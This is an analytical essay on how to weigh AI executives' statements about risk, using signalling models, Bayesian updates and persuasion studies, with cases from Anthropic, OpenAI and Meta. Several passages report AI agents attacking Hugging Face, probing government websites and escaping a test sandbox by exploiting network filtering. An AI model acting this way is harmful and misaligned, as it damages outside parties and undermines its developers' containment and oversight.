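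### How much cheap talk can convey

Most risk statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

In their best-known example, adapted here to AI, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows the number. The listener chooses a level of precaution and wants it to equal the danger. The speaker wants the precaution to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, the bias *b*, and both sides know *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precaution chosen and the one it wanted.

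If the true danger is 0.5 and the speaker's bias is 0.1, the speaker wants the listener to choose 0.6 and is tempted to report 0.6. The listener knows this and subtracts 0.1. The speaker expects the subtraction and reports 0.7. As each keeps adjusting to the other, exact numbers soon stop telling the listener anything about the true danger.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the speaker says "low" when the danger is below some boundary *x* and "high" when it is above. A listener who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and one who hears "high" chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. The speaker has no reason to cheat if, at exactly *x*, the two words are equally attractive. That happens when the precaution the speaker wants, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between the listener's two choices:

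*x* + *b* = 1/4 + *x*/2, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the listener chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. The speaker can't credibly add a third word such as "medium" unless the bias is below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches zero. At that bias or above, the speaker would say "high" whatever the danger was, so the listener learns nothing.

When a speaker likes alarm, "low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. For a speaker who prefers calm, the boundary moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise word. People would therefore learn more if Huang said that AI was dangerous than they do when Amodei says it.

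If Amodei's or Huang's bias is anything like 0.1 on this scale, his audience should take his figure, 25 percent for Amodei and zero for Huang, to mean only "high" or "low". The model leaves out a lot, though. Executives don't know the true danger, and they speak repeatedly to people who remember, so a dated forecast can hurt their reputation somewhat if it fails.

The model also assumes that the listener knows whether the speaker overstates or understates the risk, and people disagree about which AI executives do. Suppose an executive puts the danger at 0.6. If he overstates by 0.1, the listener should subtract 0.1. If he understates by 0.1, the truth is 0.7, and subtracting 0.1 gives 0.5, which is twice as far off as his own estimate. Listeners face this problem with Anthropic, whose leaders have commercial reasons both to sound alarmed and to sound calm.

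A listener can be better off not knowing which way a speaker is biased. If biases of +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely, the listener no longer corrects in one direction, and the speaker has less reason to exaggerate. The boundary becomes 0.4 for a speaker who prefers alarm and 0.6 for one who prefers calm. When the danger lies between those points, the word the listener hears depends only on who is speaking. Even so, the listener's average squared error is about 0.026, compared with 0.031 when the bias is known and 0.083 when the speaker says nothing. Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász showed in 2008 that not knowing the direction of an expert's bias can help the listener.

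That result holds only if listeners agree on how likely each bias is, and people who listen to AI executives don't agree. Some discount Amodei's warnings as marketing, while others assume the risk is greater than he says because he has shares to sell. At most one of these groups is correcting in the right direction.

### What the companies' acts cost them

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a speaker who didn't believe the message. Suppose an act costs a company *C* and earns it *R* in reputation, sales or political favour. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will act only if *R* is larger than *C*. A company that does believe in it also counts the safety it thinks the act will bring, *S*, and will act if *R* + *S* is larger than *C*. The act therefore separates the two companies only when *C* is between *R* and *R* + *S*. Below that range both will act, and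 above it neither will.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

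The first big test of that arrangement came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators shared their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That reason makes sense both for a company worried about a race and for one that wants to win it. Readers at least know about the redactions, because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

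Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. These are good reasons to want a government inspector instead. But a company that wanted only a favorable review would have been taking a risk with METR. In a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

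Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, looks less independent. Anthropic announced in September that Accenture would embed staff to test its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding product. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It has also said that pooled or government money would be a better way to fund evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or report.

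Anthropic's share, $200 million a year, is about 0.6 percent of its annual revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. The chance of a damaging report is a greater burden than the expense. An insincere company might accept that chance if it could control the report's contents, so each important redaction makes this signal less valuable.

Letting evaluators in doesn't distinguish the companies well either. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part in an earlier pilot that looked at AI agents used inside the companies. Meta joined even though Zuckerberg has mostly been reassuring about risk.

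Altman promised assessors employee-level access on the same day Amodei did. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, but the terms are narrower than what Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had offered.

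That September, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. It reasoned that testing the finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The OpenAI pilot covers training and internal use, so it fills much of that gap. It also lets Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules for the assessors on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods that go further than those most executives accept.

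Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits the company for running the pilot voluntarily but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House commitment, which required less. A company that wanted only to look responsible could easily have offered a short pilot with agreed limits. Keeping the pledge in full would have been a stronger signal.

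OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, a few weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026) reports that one kind of training on the latest model intended for customers stopped for two weeks, and that the company's largest training run of that kind was still on hold.

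On 25 September OpenAI again halted training and testing of its newest models. Five days earlier, an agent in a test environment had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run involved and start a new one. ChatGPT and the service for developers continued as usual. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

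The pauses cost more than any speech, because abandoning a training run wastes computing time. But they don't prove that conviction was the only motive, since there were other reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company and had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. A chief executive who dismissed the risk of extinction might also have paused on a lawyer's advice.

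OpenAI may also have needed its training chips to serve customers. Between the two pauses, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of the new Astra model had left the company short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company gives up less by pausing training when it can use the chips for paying customers who are waiting. Astra's release is also hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI's concern about risk was sincere. OpenAI had paused some testing of the model in early August because of its hacking ability, and by 11 September it was on sale. The company may have fixed the problem in between, but outsiders can't tell from the dates.

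**Anthropic and the Pentagon.** Refusing to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons probably cost Anthropic more than anything else on this list. The Pentagon contract was small for the company, but being designated a supply-chain risk can drive away customers who do business with the government. Officials had threatened the designation before Anthropic refused, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

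Anthropic also got some benefit from the refusal, as Claude's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within days. But few companies that cared only about money would have defied the Defense Department for a week of downloads. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about surveillance and weapons. It is much weaker evidence that they mean what they say about extinction, since a person can object to autonomous weapons without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

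Cowen's proposed test, spending on computing power, is a poor signal of whether a company believes its own warnings. A company that didn't believe them would buy all the chips it could, and so would one that believed them but thought the world safer with itself in front, which is Anthropic's account of its strategy. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are therefore weak evidence of whether it believes its warnings, with a likelihood ratio near 1. Cancelling a large part of them would be stronger evidence that it does, because a company interested only in winning would never do that.

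Individuals' actions are often easier to interpret than companies' actions. For example, Kokotajlo had no product of his own to sell when he put his OpenAI shares at risk to stay free to criticise the company.

All these acts are evidence of what people believe, but a sincere person can be wrong. Huang may be entirely sincere too. A listener who accepts that a speaker is sincere still has to assess the speaker's judgement, and a willingness to give up money doesn't show that it is good.

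### What the public makes of the companies

Americans were already sceptical before the incidents of 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys conducted in the second half of 2024 and published in April 2025, 59 percent of American adults and 55 percent of AI experts said they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A Gallup survey for Bentley University in May 2025 found that 31 percent of Americans trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent in 2023.

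These polls measure trust in companies' conduct, not belief in what their leaders say. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may find Amodei's warnings more believable for that reason, or may dismiss them as advertising. So we can't tell from low trust whether people discount the warnings or the reassurances too much.

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across four topics, the net shift in opinion towards the article was about 23 percent for trusted sources and about 7 percent for distrusted ones. When the researchers asked again four weeks later, the difference had gone. Students had kept some of the content and stopped connecting it with the source. Later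 studies found this delayed effect mainly when people learned the source after reading the message.

People online often read a quotation before they notice who said it. A reader who properly discounts Huang's zero or Amodei's 25 percent today may remember the number next month but forget to discount it.

Audiences seem to notice when a speaker argues against interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker prosecutors, but at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. People were reasoning roughly in line with the likelihood ratio. This is harder to do with AI because listeners first have to know where the speaker's interest lies, and they can disagree about whether a model seller's warning is an admission against interest or a form of advertising.

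### Believing too easily, and refusing to believe

It is easy to trust executives too much, because the job that gives them expertise also biases them. When a chief executive describes an unreleased model, almost nobody outside the company can check, and the same description can be both frightening and impressive. In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day the company announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. That figure supports Pachocki's statement, since AI that speeds up research is a reason to worry about the pace, but it would also be useful in a sales presentation.

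The opposite mistake is to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it. When evidence is available, the speaker's motive hardly matters. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, spent years disputing the science. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and critics noticed that it was well placed to sell the substitutes. They had a point about the motive, but British scientists had already measured the ozone hole from Antarctica and published the result in 1985. Anyone who rejected the danger because DuPont now stood to gain would have been wrong.

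Readers can also check some claims about AI against other accounts, without deciding whether Altman is sincere. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, confirmed OpenAI's account of it, which a sceptic could otherwise have dismissed as the company boasting about how capable its agents were. The evidence is more mixed for the summer's incidents on federal websites, which came to light in September. Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. When Condon wrote, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department had found no sign of any effect on its systems.

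METR's May review shows how to treat a reassurance in the same way. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how its staff used its models, that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was very low. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR didn't cite Anthropic's commercial interest in releasing a product, and its objections would be just as strong without that interest.

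### A procedure, and two statements to try it on

A reader who comes across a risk statement can do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Write down the claim itself, including the kind of harm and any date, and separate it from whatever policy the speaker wants.
2. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. If there is enough of it, judge the claim on that and skip to step 5.
3. Guess how likely this speaker was to say this if it were true, and then if it were false. Past statements help with the second guess more than the size of the speaker's shareholding does.
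4. Count speakers with the same incentive, or the same source of information, as little more than one.
5. Check whether the speaker has done anything that would be too expensive for someone who didn't believe it.

Two statements from August 2026 are easy to compare because both speakers knew about the same attack. On August 18, OpenAI warned in an announcement quoted by ABC News that building and testing models inside the company gets riskier as the models improve. The next day, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's argument that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI, rather than AI itself.

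OpenAI's claim is modest, since it concerns accidents inside laboratories, not extinction. The company would quite possibly have made it even if it were false, because after an embarrassing break-in, "our models are becoming very powerful" sounds better than "our test environment had a hole in it". If the probability of OpenAI making the claim were 0.8 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, a reader who initially gave it a 30 percent chance of being true would move to about 36 percent.

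A month later, another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment, which was stronger evidence for the claim than the statement was. If the reader thinks a second escape was three times as likely if the claim was true, belief rises from 36 percent to about 63 percent. A factor of three may be too high, because the agent exploited poor filtering of network traffic, which a company can have however capable its models are. The pause that came with the statement adds a little evidence of sincerity, but the more OpenAI gained from having chips free for its customers, the weaker that evidence is.

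Zuckerberg's claim is harder to assess because it combines a warning about one danger with reassurance about another, AI itself. He has offered similar reassurance since at least April 2024, and it suits a company that trails the leaders and would lose most if they pulled away. He would probably have offered it whether or not AI itself is a serious danger. If the probability that he would do so is 0.9 when AI is not a serious danger and 0.8 when it is, a reader who thought there was a 30 percent chance of serious danger would lower that to about 28 percent.

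By the time Zuckerberg spoke, ABC News had counted Meta among the companies that had disclosed hacks carried out by their own AI systems. He could reply that these were contained accidents and that a monopoly would be worse. He may be right, but none of those hacks happened because too few companies had the technology. A reader should give these incidents more weight than the two percentage points his opinion was worth, and should pay close attention if he ever asks for a rule that would delay one of Meta's own models.
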